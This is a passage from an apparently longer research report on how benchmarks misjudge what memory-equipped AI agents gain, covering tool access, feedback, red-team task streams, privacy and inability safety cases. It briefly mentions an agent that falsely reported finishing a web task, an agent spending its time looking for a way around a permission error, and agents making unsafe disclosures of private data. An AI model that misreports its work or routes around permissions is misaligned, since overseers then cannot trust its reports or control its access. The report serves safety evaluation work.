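| Searching and reading files | 32.4 | 8.4 |
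| Editing and writing files | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| Calling a stored skill | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Using the web | 1.1 | under 0.1 |
| Asking the user | 0.4 | under 0.1 |

The total variation distance between the two columns, including the tools left out of the table, is about 0.35, so one platform can contain two quite different patterns of tool use. A benchmark without a command line would lack the main tool in both patterns, while one without web access would miss little of this platform's tool use. Agents called stored skills more than three times as often in automatic tasks, which fits the finding that these tasks often repeat.

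Call counts record which tools agents used, but not which tools they had permission to use or what they tried and failed to do. They can also make an essential tool look unimportant because agents rarely call it. For example, an agent may call a deployment service once after fifty commands, but if the test omits that service, the agent can't learn how to finish the job.

### A script that works in only one place

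Suppose a test gives the coding agent an administrator's account in a disposable copy of the company's systems. The agent works out how to apply a change to the database and saves the steps as a script that works on most later tasks. In deployment, the agent has a read-only account, and a developer applies the changes it prepares. The script fails with a "permission denied" error, and on some tasks the agent uses up its time looking for a way around it.

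The reverse can happen when the test has no network access. The agent writes a script that compares the project's packages with the company's package registry. The script never helps in the test because it can't connect, but in deployment it would connect and solve most tasks of this kind. The following figures are invented, with 20 tasks in each row.

| Script | Conditions | Solved without memory | Solved with memory | Gain in points |
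|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the database | Test, administrator's account | 8 | 16 | +40 |
| Changes the database | Deployment, read-only account | 8 | 6 | −10 |
| Checks packages | Test, no network | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Checks packages | Deployment, network available | 10 | 16 | +30 |

The earlier formula for the average gain can include permissions. Let *p* be the share of tasks with a useful precedent on which the agent may run the stored procedure, and *c* the effect of trying a procedure that it may not run. The gain on tasks with a precedent is then

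*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *c*.

With *a* = 20, *c* = −5 and *p* = 0.5, this comes to 7.5 points instead of 20. In a stream with a recurrence of 0.70 and a loss of 2 points on the other tasks, the average gain falls from 13.4 to about 4.7 points.

An evaluator can measure this loss by letting the agent build its memory with the test's permissions and then running the agent with the deployment's permissions. The harness can also reduce the loss. Zhou and colleagues' definition of a skill includes the conditions under which it applies, and these could list the account and services a script needs. The agent could then skip a script it has no permission to run and follow the written steps as far as its account allows.

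### The access experiment in Adaptive Auto-Harness

Liu and colleagues ran a small experiment in which agents received search credentials while their harness evolved. The experiment used 85 forecasting questions and compared three arms that began with the same harness.

The static arm kept the same harness throughout and had no credentials. The other two arms revised their harness between batches and had credentials for two search services, Exa and Serper. After the first 20 questions, the researchers, acting as a human operator, sent each of these two arms one message. In the Specified message, they recommended particular kinds of primary source. In the Generic message, they asked for better searching without naming any sources. No real operators took part, and a script replied "skip" at the four later points where an operator could have stepped in.

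On the 65 questions after the message, the static arm answered 36 correctly, Specified 40, and Generic 48. The next table groups all 85 questions by the source needed to answer them.

| Source required | Questions | Static | Specified | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 14 | 12 | 18 |
| Open web | 20 | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| Public data service | 20 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Specialist site | 19 | 8 | 13 | 14 |
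| Non-English or restricted source | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The results for specialist sites are consistent with search access helping. But on questions that needed the open web, both arms with credentials did worse than the static arm. Generic also beat Specified by eight questions after the message, although both had the same credentials. The difference between Specified and the static arm was only half as large, so it is poor evidence for an effect of access.

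Even a much larger version of this experiment could not measure the effect of access on learning. The static arm lacked credentials and harness revisions and ran in a different computing region, so any of these differences could explain its lower score. The leaked answers in the forecasting stream are another problem. The experiment provides some evidence that a more specific message is not necessarily more useful. Liu and colleagues draw only that conclusion and warn against attributing the gains over the static arm to guidance alone.

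Separating access from memory takes four runs. Suppose they gave these scores.

| | No memory | Memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without credentials | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| With credentials | 46 | 60 | 14 |

Here credentials add 6 points without memory and raise the gain from memory by 9. An experiment that measured only the 40 and the 60 would show a 20-point difference but could not separate these effects. Liu and colleagues' experiment had only the equivalent of these two conditions. Yao and colleagues tested the robot in all four combinations, with and without the robot-control model and with and without lessons, so their result is better evidence that tools affect learning.

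### Feedback after every round

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MetaClaw-Bench, a benchmark in which corrections arrive immediately. It has 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays. Its first part covers 30 days, each with 10 to 15 rounds in one workspace, and each new question includes the result of the previous round. Some questions are multiple choice, and others require the agent to edit or create files, which a program then checks.

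When an agent fails, a language model analyses the attempt and writes a skill for later tasks. Without changing the model's weights, these skills raised accuracy in the first part from 41.1 to 44.0 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 21.4 to 28.3 percent for Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model. The agents without skills received the same corrections, so these gains measure only what the skills added to the corrections.

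Many of the skills concern rules that an agent could hardly discover on its own. On day 19, the task was to mark two items on a project board as done. GPT-5.2 without skills edited the file directly and scored zero because it hadn't made a backup first. With a skill learned on day 2, it made the backup and passed. The request didn't mention backups, so an agent judging its own work would probably have accepted the direct edit. In a company, the agent might learn the rule only after somebody lost a file.

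Xia and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves and caution that the size of the gains may not carry over to real workloads. The feedback is one reason, because few coworkers review every file an agent edits before giving it the next task.

Some benchmarks provide even more feedback. In the WebArena tests reported in *Hippo* (2026), a language model that judges each attempt receives the official result and the reference answer. Its diagnosis, which can contain values from the reference answer, goes to the components that write the memory. ReasoningBank, a competing method, also receives official results and reference answers in this comparison. When Yan and colleagues tested ReasoningBank in AgentStream, it had only its own judgement and whatever the environment returned, such as error messages. The two tests of ReasoningBank therefore measure different things, and the AgentStream test is closer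 to a deployment in which nobody marks the agent's work.

### Varying the feedback for the same agent

*Evo-Harness* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) varied the feedback while keeping the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the learning method the same. It used two test sets, SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 software issues, and CL-Bench, which has 1,899 reasoning tasks and is unrelated to Continual Learning Bench. The table gives the percentage solved.

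| Feedback | CL-Bench | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 29.54 | 63.67 |
| The agent's own judgement | 27.96 | 61.67 |
| Success or failure only | 29.86 | 67.33 |
| Error messages and other diagnostics | 34.02 | 67.00 |

On CL-Bench, nearly all of the 4.5-point gain depended on diagnostics. If the deployment had reported only success or failure, the gain would have been 0.3 points. On SWE-bench Lite, results under the two kinds of outside feedback differed by one issue.

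Wei and colleagues conclude that an agent's own judgement can mislead it. Their method writes a lesson only after an apparent failure, so an agent that mistakes a failure for a success learns nothing from it. In one web task, an agent reported that it had switched off an email label, but the checker found the label still on. The evidence that self-assessment makes an agent worse is weaker. If results improved on a tenth of the tasks and worsened on another tenth, the margin of error would be about 2 points on CL-Bench and 5 on SWE-bench Lite, and the losses on both benchmarks fall within those margins. In AgentStream, self-assessment went with small average gains.

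Yao and colleagues ran a similar test with the robot on eight tasks, with 20 attempts at each. The agent succeeded in 73.8 percent of attempts when it saw the official result after each one, and in 65.0 percent when it didn't. The effect varied widely by task. Seeing official results raised success from 45 to 95 percent on placing utensils but lowered it from 90 to 65 percent on inserting a peg. The average difference was 8.8 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the eight tasks, of about 24 points on either side. The test shows that an agent can learn without official results, but provides little evidence of how much they help.

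*AMemGym* (2026) tested assistants that revise how they manage their memory of long conversations. Assistants with feedback did better than one that never changed, and complete feedback produced the largest and steadiest improvement.

Feedback can be hard to remove completely. Liu and colleagues planned to compare versions with and without feedback, but in the later full-length runs both still had access to the outcomes. Evaluators should therefore search the agent's files and logs for outcomes before describing a run as free of feedback.

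### Late and missing feedback

*From Memory to Skills* (2026) describes feedback from outside the agent as more reliable than the agent's own reflections but often sparse and delayed, which makes it hard to tell which action caused the result. For example, if a customer complains three weeks after a release with thirty changes, the agent has to work out which change caused the problem before it can write a useful note.

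Delayed feedback does little harm when a lesson stays true. If the coding agent does ten tasks a week for six weeks and breaks a naming rule on its first task, an immediate correction can help with the other 59 tasks, and one that arrives after the tenth task can still help with 50. Delay does much more harm when the environment keeps changing. In the earlier example, a change made a note wrong about every 22 tasks. If the agent learned of each mistake only from a reviewer, ten tasks later, it could be using an outdated note for nearly half of the stream.

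Liu and colleagues built delay into their market stream by withholding the explicit score until the market had settled. Other benchmarks could release each result after as many tasks as an agent would complete before receiving it in deployment. They could also omit some results, but the omissions should follow a realistic pattern. People tend to report the failures they notice, so silence may mean that the work was good or that nobody looked at it.

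An agent can also ask the user questions. In Zheng and colleagues' trace, the median wait for an answer was 47 seconds, and one wait in a hundred lasted more than 25 minutes. Questions were rare, though, and agents running scheduled jobs asked almost none. An answer given during a task also doesn't show whether the finished result was right.

For each task, the company can record whether feedback arrived, how many tasks later it came, and whether it included a reason. Failed tests, review comments and reverted changes all count as feedback. The agent should then receive this feedback on the same schedule when the stream is replayed.

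### When access and feedback bias the result

A test with restricted tools understates the gain from learning when the deployed agent can observe more, keep more files or run procedures that the test blocks. The bias is largest for work that depends on private services, where the agent has the most to learn from experience. It is small if the agent's work does not use the missing tools. A task stream without outside feedback also understates the gain for a coding agent whose changes go through automatic tests and detailed reviews.

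A test overstates the gain from learning when the agent's best procedures need permissions or services that it won't have in deployment, or when the agent learns rules from feedback that it won't get there, as with the backup copies in MetaClaw-Bench. But more access can also reduce the gain by making memory unnecessary, as at the company with a well-documented database.

An inability argument should assume the access and feedback that an attacker could supply. An attacker can run the agent on their own computer, give it stolen passwords and let it install any program. Attacks on a network also provide clear feedback, because a password either works or doesn't. Suppose the agent with a cold-start score of 40 and a threshold of 50 reached 45 with a memory built on self-assessment alone. If official results added 8.8 points, their average gain for the robot, the agent would reach 53.8, which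 is above the threshold. Evaluators should let the agent build its memory with the widest access and the most informative feedback that the red team considers realistic. They should also test whether a memory built under tight restrictions becomes dangerous when the agent gets more permissions, since a script that fails today may run once somebody obtains the right password.

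## Judging whether a benchmark overstates or understates

When a benchmark is compared with a deployment in all five respects, some differences often raise the measured gain while others lower it. The following procedure can be used to judge whether the benchmark overstates or understates the gain overall.

1. Profile the deployment. Its logs show the mix of tasks, how many have a useful precedent, how often a change makes a note wrong, who shares the memory, and what tools and feedback the agent gets.
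2. Profile the benchmark in the same units, with the same rules for what counts as one task and what counts as a precedent.
3. Decide for each difference whether it makes the benchmark overstate or understate the gain.
4. Where the two streams have categories in common, reweight the benchmark's results to match the deployment.
5. Where they have none, run new tests.
6. State the deployment and the claim that the verdict covers, the direction and rough size of the error, and which differences nobody has tested.

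The table gives the conditions for the third step.

| Difference | Overstates the gain when | Understates the gain when |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | the benchmark's tasks have more useful precedents than the deployment's | they have fewer, as when independent tasks form the stream |
| Diversity | the benchmark separates kinds of work that share one memory in deployment and have little in common | the deployment's kinds of work share an environment, so notes from one help with another |
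| Change over time | the benchmark stays the same while the deployment makes notes outdated | the stream is too short for lessons to accumulate, or changes more often than the deployment |
| Number of users | the benchmark pools notes that the deployment keeps apart | the benchmark has one user, while the deployment pools procedures for tasks each user seldom meets |
| Access to tools | the agent learns from permissions or feedback that it won't have in deployment | the deployed agent can observe more, keep more or run more |

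The bug-fix stream in Continual Learning Bench has only 19 issues, all handled by one agent, and they come from two public projects that models may have seen in training. If the coding agent's forty developers share one memory, these differences probably make the stream understate the coding agent's gain. But the benchmark agent also learns its score after every issue and never has to use the same memory for release notes, which are reasons to expect the stream to overstate the gain. Counting the differences can't show which way the stream errs overall, because one large difference can outweigh four small ones.

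### Reweighting the results

For adjusting RealClawBench scores to a deployment's mix of work, Lv and colleagues multiply the average score in each category by that category's share of deployed sessions and add up the results. The same calculation works for gain:

expected gain = Σ *p*(*c*) × gain(*c*),

where *p*(*c*) is the share of category *c* in the deployment.

Suppose half of a company's tasks are bug fixes, 30 percent are questions about code and 20 percent are release notes. A benchmark shows a gain of 12 points on bug fixes and 4 on questions, but it contains no release notes. The first two categories contribute 0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.2 points to the overall gain. If the gain on release notes could be anything from −10 to +30 points, the overall gain is between 5.2 and 13.2. A small test on release notes would narrow this range far more than another thousand bug fixes. When a benchmark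 is at a distance of 1.000 from the deployment, as WebArena is from OpenClaw, it has no results that can be reweighted to narrow the range.

Reweighting can also make an estimate depend heavily on a few tasks. RealClawBench has about 24 tasks that consist of executing commands. An organisation whose agents mostly execute commands would base its estimate largely on those 24. If memory changed the result on a fifth of them, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points.

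The method also assumes that the gain within a category is the same in both streams. If recurrence differs between the streams, the evaluator should also weight tasks that have a useful precedent separately from those that don't, as described earlier.

### Why the directions cannot simply be added

Pooling many users' notes raises recurrence but also adds irrelevant notes, so it can raise or lower the gain. In the table, pooling raises recurrence from 0.30 to 0.48, the same 18-point increase as in the earlier pooling calculation. The table's other values are illustrative.

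| Memory | Recurrence | Gain with a precedent | Gain without one | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 0.30 | +20 | −2 | +4.6 |
| Pooled, no extra interference | 0.48 | +20 | −2 | +8.6 |
| Pooled, irrelevant notes do more harm | 0.48 | +20 | −8 | +5.4 |
| Pooled, and useful notes are harder to find | 0.48 | +14 | −8 | +2.6 |

A single-user benchmark would understate the gain in the second and third cases and overstate it in the fourth. Pooling increases recurrence, but to tell whether the benchmark overstates or understates the gain, the evaluator also has to measure how much interference pooling adds.

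Other differences between a benchmark and a deployment also interact. Good documentation makes many pooled notes redundant, so a benchmark that lacks both documentation and pooled notes may be closer to the deployment than one that lacks only documentation. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* points out that when agents add skills as they work, the evaluation also tests the order of tasks and the rules for accepting skills. A skill library that works well after one sequence of tasks may not work as well after another.

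Changing several conditions together is the best way to find interactions between them. Testing every combination of five differences would take 32 streams, but seven are enough for a first check: the original benchmark, five versions with one change each, and one with all five changes. If the joint effect is far from the sum of the separate effects, the evaluator should trust the joint result and then test the differences with the largest effects in pairs.

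### The missing comparison

The most direct way to check whether a benchmark overstates or understates an agent's gain from memory would be to run the agent with and without memory on both the benchmark stream and its deployed stream, then compare the two gains. No published study appears to have done this.

GitHub tested memory for Copilot's code-review agent both offline and in live use. For the offline test, agents first filled the memory with notes while working through older tasks from the same repositories. GitHub deliberately included many notes from branches that developers had abandoned. Memory raised the reviewer's precision by 3 percent and its recall by 4 percent. In the live test, according to Blockchain News, positive feedback on review comments rose by 2 percent. It is mildly reassuring that all three measures improved, but the sizes of the offline and live gains can't be compared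 directly because there is no way to convert precision into developers' approval. The abandoned branches also made the offline memory worse than usual, so the offline test may have understated the gain.

*A/B Agent* (2026) describes an agent that designs changes to recommendation systems and evaluates it offline and on 10 percent of a company's production traffic. The live tests compared the agent's strategies with a control group, so they show whether the strategies worked but not how much the agent's memory contributed to them.

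### Average gain and the most favourable case

A company deciding whether memory is worth its cost needs the average gain over all its work. An inability argument depends instead on the most an agent could gain in the work where experience accumulates best.

Consider an agent that solves 20 percent of a set of dangerous proxy tasks from a cold start, when the evaluators have set the limit at 30 percent. In its deployment, 30 percent of tasks have a useful precedent. Memory adds 20 points on those tasks and takes away 2 points on the others, so the average score is

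20 + 0.30 × 20 − 0.70 × 2 = 24.6 percent,

which is below the limit. But if every task has a useful precedent, the score is 20 + 20 = 40 percent, which is well above it. The agent crosses the limit once about 55 percent of its tasks have a precedent, and an attacker who works on one target for weeks could easily exceed that.

Averaging over users hides the problem even more. If one user in a thousand builds a memory that takes the agent to 40 percent while everyone else's agent stays at 20, the average is 20.02 percent, which is accurate but almost useless for judging what that one user could do.

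The maximum may be higher than 40 percent, because some precedents help more than the average one. The evaluators need a stream in which each task builds on the last, and it should be long enough for the gain to level off.

### Persistent and reset agents in Continual AutoResearch

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's earlier work helps it with machine-learning research. Their environment has nine families of three to five related tasks, such as forecasting traffic or finding the equation behind noisy data. For each task, an agent usually has 30 minutes to write code, run experiments and choose a final solution. A persistent agent keeps its conversation and files from one task to the next, while a reset agent starts each task with a new session and a clean workspace.

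The researchers scored every solution on hidden test data and converted the results to a common scale of 0 to 100. The search score is the best result found so far, averaged over the time available, so it rewards finding a good solution early. The table compares the persistent and reset versions of five agents and leaves out the first task of each stream, when neither version has any experience.

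| Agent | Final score when reset | Gain in final score | Largest gain in any family | Gain in search score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +0.9 | +6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +1.4 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +4.3 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +5.0 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +41.2 | +20.9 |

Experience helped all five agents find good solutions sooner, but it made little difference to most of their final scores. The persistent agents' best solutions were ahead by an average of 24.0 points after a quarter of the time, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. Much of the early lead came from producing a first working solution sooner, which took Sonnet 7.7 minutes with its earlier work and 16.3 minutes without it.

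The size of the gain therefore depends on the deadline. If an attacker has unlimited time, a reset agent may catch up, and a cold-start test could be a roughly accurate measure of what the agent can achieve. If defenders are likely to notice the attack within minutes, the early lead matters more. A risk assessment should specify how much time the attacker has, and the test should use the same limit.

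An average can also be far below the most favourable case. Sonnet gained 7.6 points on average but 41.2 points in the family where agents had to find equations. An inability argument based on the average would have left out a gain more than five times as large.

The 41.2 is a weak estimate of what Sonnet would gain in a repeat of the test. It comes from four tasks that each version attempted once, and it is the largest of 45 results, so luck probably contributed to it. Three of the other four agents did worse on the same task family when they had their earlier work. Qin and colleagues repeated the full comparison only for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose gain in final score varied by up to 0.75 points between runs. The average losses of GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus are about that size, so they could well be due to chance. Sonnet's result is still a good reason to test more equation tasks before concluding that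 an inability argument holds.

Experience also brought a weaker model close to a stronger one. Sonnet scored 77.9 with experience from its earlier work, and Opus scored 79.9 without any. When neither had experience, Sonnet was almost ten points behind. A developer who considers Sonnet safe because it is clearly weaker than Opus would need to check that it is still clearly weaker after gaining experience.

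As in Continual Learning Bench, the tasks were designed to share structure, which probably raises the average gain. But the streams are very short, and on the synthetic tasks the advantage in search tended to grow with each task for four of the five agents. Longer streams of related tasks might therefore produce larger gains than this study found.

### A warm-start test with copied memory

When an agent is already in use, evaluators can test it with the memory it has built. They copy the memory after, for instance, one, three and six months, and give the agent the same proxy tasks with each copy. The copies are read-only, so an attempt at one task can't help with the next.

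*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to study harmful mistakes, such as putting one patient's details in a reply to another. It also shows why simply watching an agent over time is misleading. An agent that answered 1,867 emails from one Enron employee's mailbox made more and more unsafe disclosures, but so did an agent without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. With fixed test requests, only the memory changed, and the rate of violations it caused still tended to rise as the memory grew.

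A capability test can use the same design with the following runs.

| Memory | What the run measures |
|---|---|
| Empty | The cold-start score |
| Copied from deployment, at several ages | The effect of ordinary use |
| Unrelated notes of about the same length | The effect of having any notes at all |
| Built by the agent on the red team's tasks | The most favourable history |
| Copied from deployment, with updates allowed | Further learning during an attack |

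In one experiment, Qin and colleagues gave agents written lessons from either the same stream or an unrelated one. For Sonnet and GPT-5.4, both kinds of lesson improved the final score by similar amounts over no lessons. Without the unrelated lessons, a control that is easy to overlook, the whole improvement would have looked like transfer from relevant experience.

Evaluators also need to repeat each run. *A-MapReduce* (2026) freezes the memory before each task, makes several independent attempts with that copy, and updates the memory only once afterwards. The attempts therefore don't influence each other, even when the agent continues to learn between tasks. Evaluators also need many different tasks, since repeated attempts at one task give little information about performance on others. Distinguishing the 24.6 percent in the earlier example from the 30 percent limit would take about 260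 independent tasks.

It can be hard to know how old a memory has to be for a test to represent deployment. *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents* (2026) froze a memory's search index at different points and tested each version on 386 later questions. The share of relevant evidence it found was unchanged after ten earlier questions, 1.3 percentage points higher after 59, and 3.2 points higher after the full history. An index that kept updating during the test did no better than the last frozen one. But the confidence intervals overlap widely, and finding evidence is only part of doing a task. In other deployments, an old memory may not be representative. Copilot's repository notes, for example, expire after 28 days.

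The run with updates allowed is what *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) calls offline-to-online evaluation, in which a system starts with prepared resources and keeps learning. Comparing it with the frozen copy's run separates what the agent started with from what it learned during the attack.

Ideally, the agent being tested should use memory it built itself. When *AMemGym* built assistants' memories from another model's conversations instead of their own, the ranking of memory designs changed. One design's score fell from 0.291 to 0.253, and it dropped three places. However, *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that a store of rules about customers' behaviour still helped when a different model read it. Rules that describe the environment probably transfer better than memories that depend on how one assistant converses. A company that replaces its model but keeps the memory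 should therefore repeat the test with the new model.

### Privacy limits on copied memory

A copied memory may contain passwords, customers' details and private conversations. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that shared memory can leak private data between users and that few studies address access control or secure deletion. Running the test could itself leak such data, especially if the evaluators work for another organisation.

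Removing sensitive material makes the test safer but may cause it to understate the gain, because notes are often useful for the names of servers, files and accounts they contain. A better option is to run the test inside the company's own systems and release only the scores. The company can replace each real password with a dummy that works in a copy of the environment, so the agent can still use its notes. It can also plant unique strings in the files that hold passwords, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did, and search the agent's replies, saved files and tool calls for those strings.

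Even with these precautions, many users will refuse to let anyone copy their agent's memory, and attackers are especially unlikely to agree. Copied memories can therefore give a good estimate of the effect of ordinary use, but the red team has to supply the history most favourable to an attacker.

### How safety cases treat gains after deployment

Published inability arguments allow for the possibility that a system will improve after its release. Clymer and colleagues give the example of an AI system that at first can't develop a biological weapon, but infers the missing steps after being trained on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. They suggest that developers can support the claim that a system will remain incapable by testing it throughout deployment, or by forecasting its capabilities, for instance from training compute, and showing that a comfortable safety margin remains.

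Forecasts based on training computation are poorly suited to an agent that learns through memory, because its notes can improve while its weights stay the same. A task stream could provide a forecast by showing how the gain from memory grows with experience. Continued testing works better, but only if the developer can see the memory, which isn't possible when someone runs an open-weight model at home.

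Clymer and colleagues also limit a safety case to a set period, the deployment window, after which the system needs a new assessment. For an agent with memory, the test stream should contain as much work as an attacker could do in that period.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. It breaks the claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk into smaller claims about particular attackers, methods and targets. One is that the system can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Capture-the-flag exercises serve as proxy tasks, with thresholds based on how well people at each level perform.

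The template requires evidence that the evaluators seriously tried to bring out the system's abilities. For the most capable attackers, this means improving prompts, tools, supporting code and fine-tuning until further work brings little improvement. The list doesn't include memory built up through use, but it could easily be added. Goemans and colleagues also recommend watching benchmark leaderboards for new ways to improve deployed models, and setting conservative thresholds in case the evaluators missed one. Watching leaderboards would help account for memory if they included task streams, and conservative thresholds would help if the margin exceeded the gain from memory in the most favourable case.

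They also plan to monitor the system after release, with procedures for revising the safety case and for withdrawing the system in an emergency. In the template, this evidence supports the claim about novel kinds of attack, while tests before deployment cover conventional attacks. But an agent could also get better at a conventional attack as it learns about a particular network, so a safety case for an agent with memory should include monitoring for both kinds of attack.

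Later work gives further reasons to treat an inability argument as temporary. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) expects such arguments to fail eventually because future systems will probably exceed the capability thresholds. Memory could cause an agent whose cold-start score is just below a threshold to cross it sooner. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that in other safety-critical industries, engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. For a learning agent, that would mean repeating the warm-start test as its memory grows.

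An agent can also cause harm without crossing any capability threshold. The medical assistant that Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe needed no unusual skill to disclose a patient's records. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) stresses that evidence about capability counts as evidence of safety only if the evaluation also measures safety-relevant behaviour. So passing an inability test would not show that the medical assistant was safe to use.

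### Do worst-case streams prove too much?

A developer might object that no agent could pass a test in which the red team chooses the history, because the red team could put a finished attack script in the memory. Any agent able to run a program would then exceed the limit. Every inability argument would fail such a test, including sound ones, and the test would measure the red team's skill more than the agent's.

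The objection is right about unrestricted memories, but evaluators can restrict them. Clymer and colleagues' inability claim covers any *realistic* deployment setting, and Goemans and colleagues match testing effort to the attacker being considered. Similarly, a red team limited to that attacker's time, money and access could choose the tasks but let the agent write its own notes. Such a stream can still be highly favourable without giving the agent the answer.

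Evaluators can also give the finished memory to a much weaker model. If the weaker model does almost as well as the stronger agent, most of the danger comes from the memory itself, and withholding the stronger agent would do little to prevent the attack. If the weaker model fails, part of the danger comes from the stronger agent's ability to use its experience.

A novice may be unable to guide an agent through a useful series of attacks but could download a skill library that an expert has built. A test of what a novice could do with the agent should therefore include memories that a novice could obtain, and evaluators should repeat it when a much better library appears.

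If the agent exceeds the limit even in a realistic stream, the developer can still restrict its memory. A provider might clear every account's memory each week so that no attacker can build on months of work, and evaluators could then test week-long streams. The safety case would rest partly on the agent's inability and partly on what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, which depends on restrictions the developer imposes. That argument holds only as long as nobody can steal the weights and run the agent without those restrictions.
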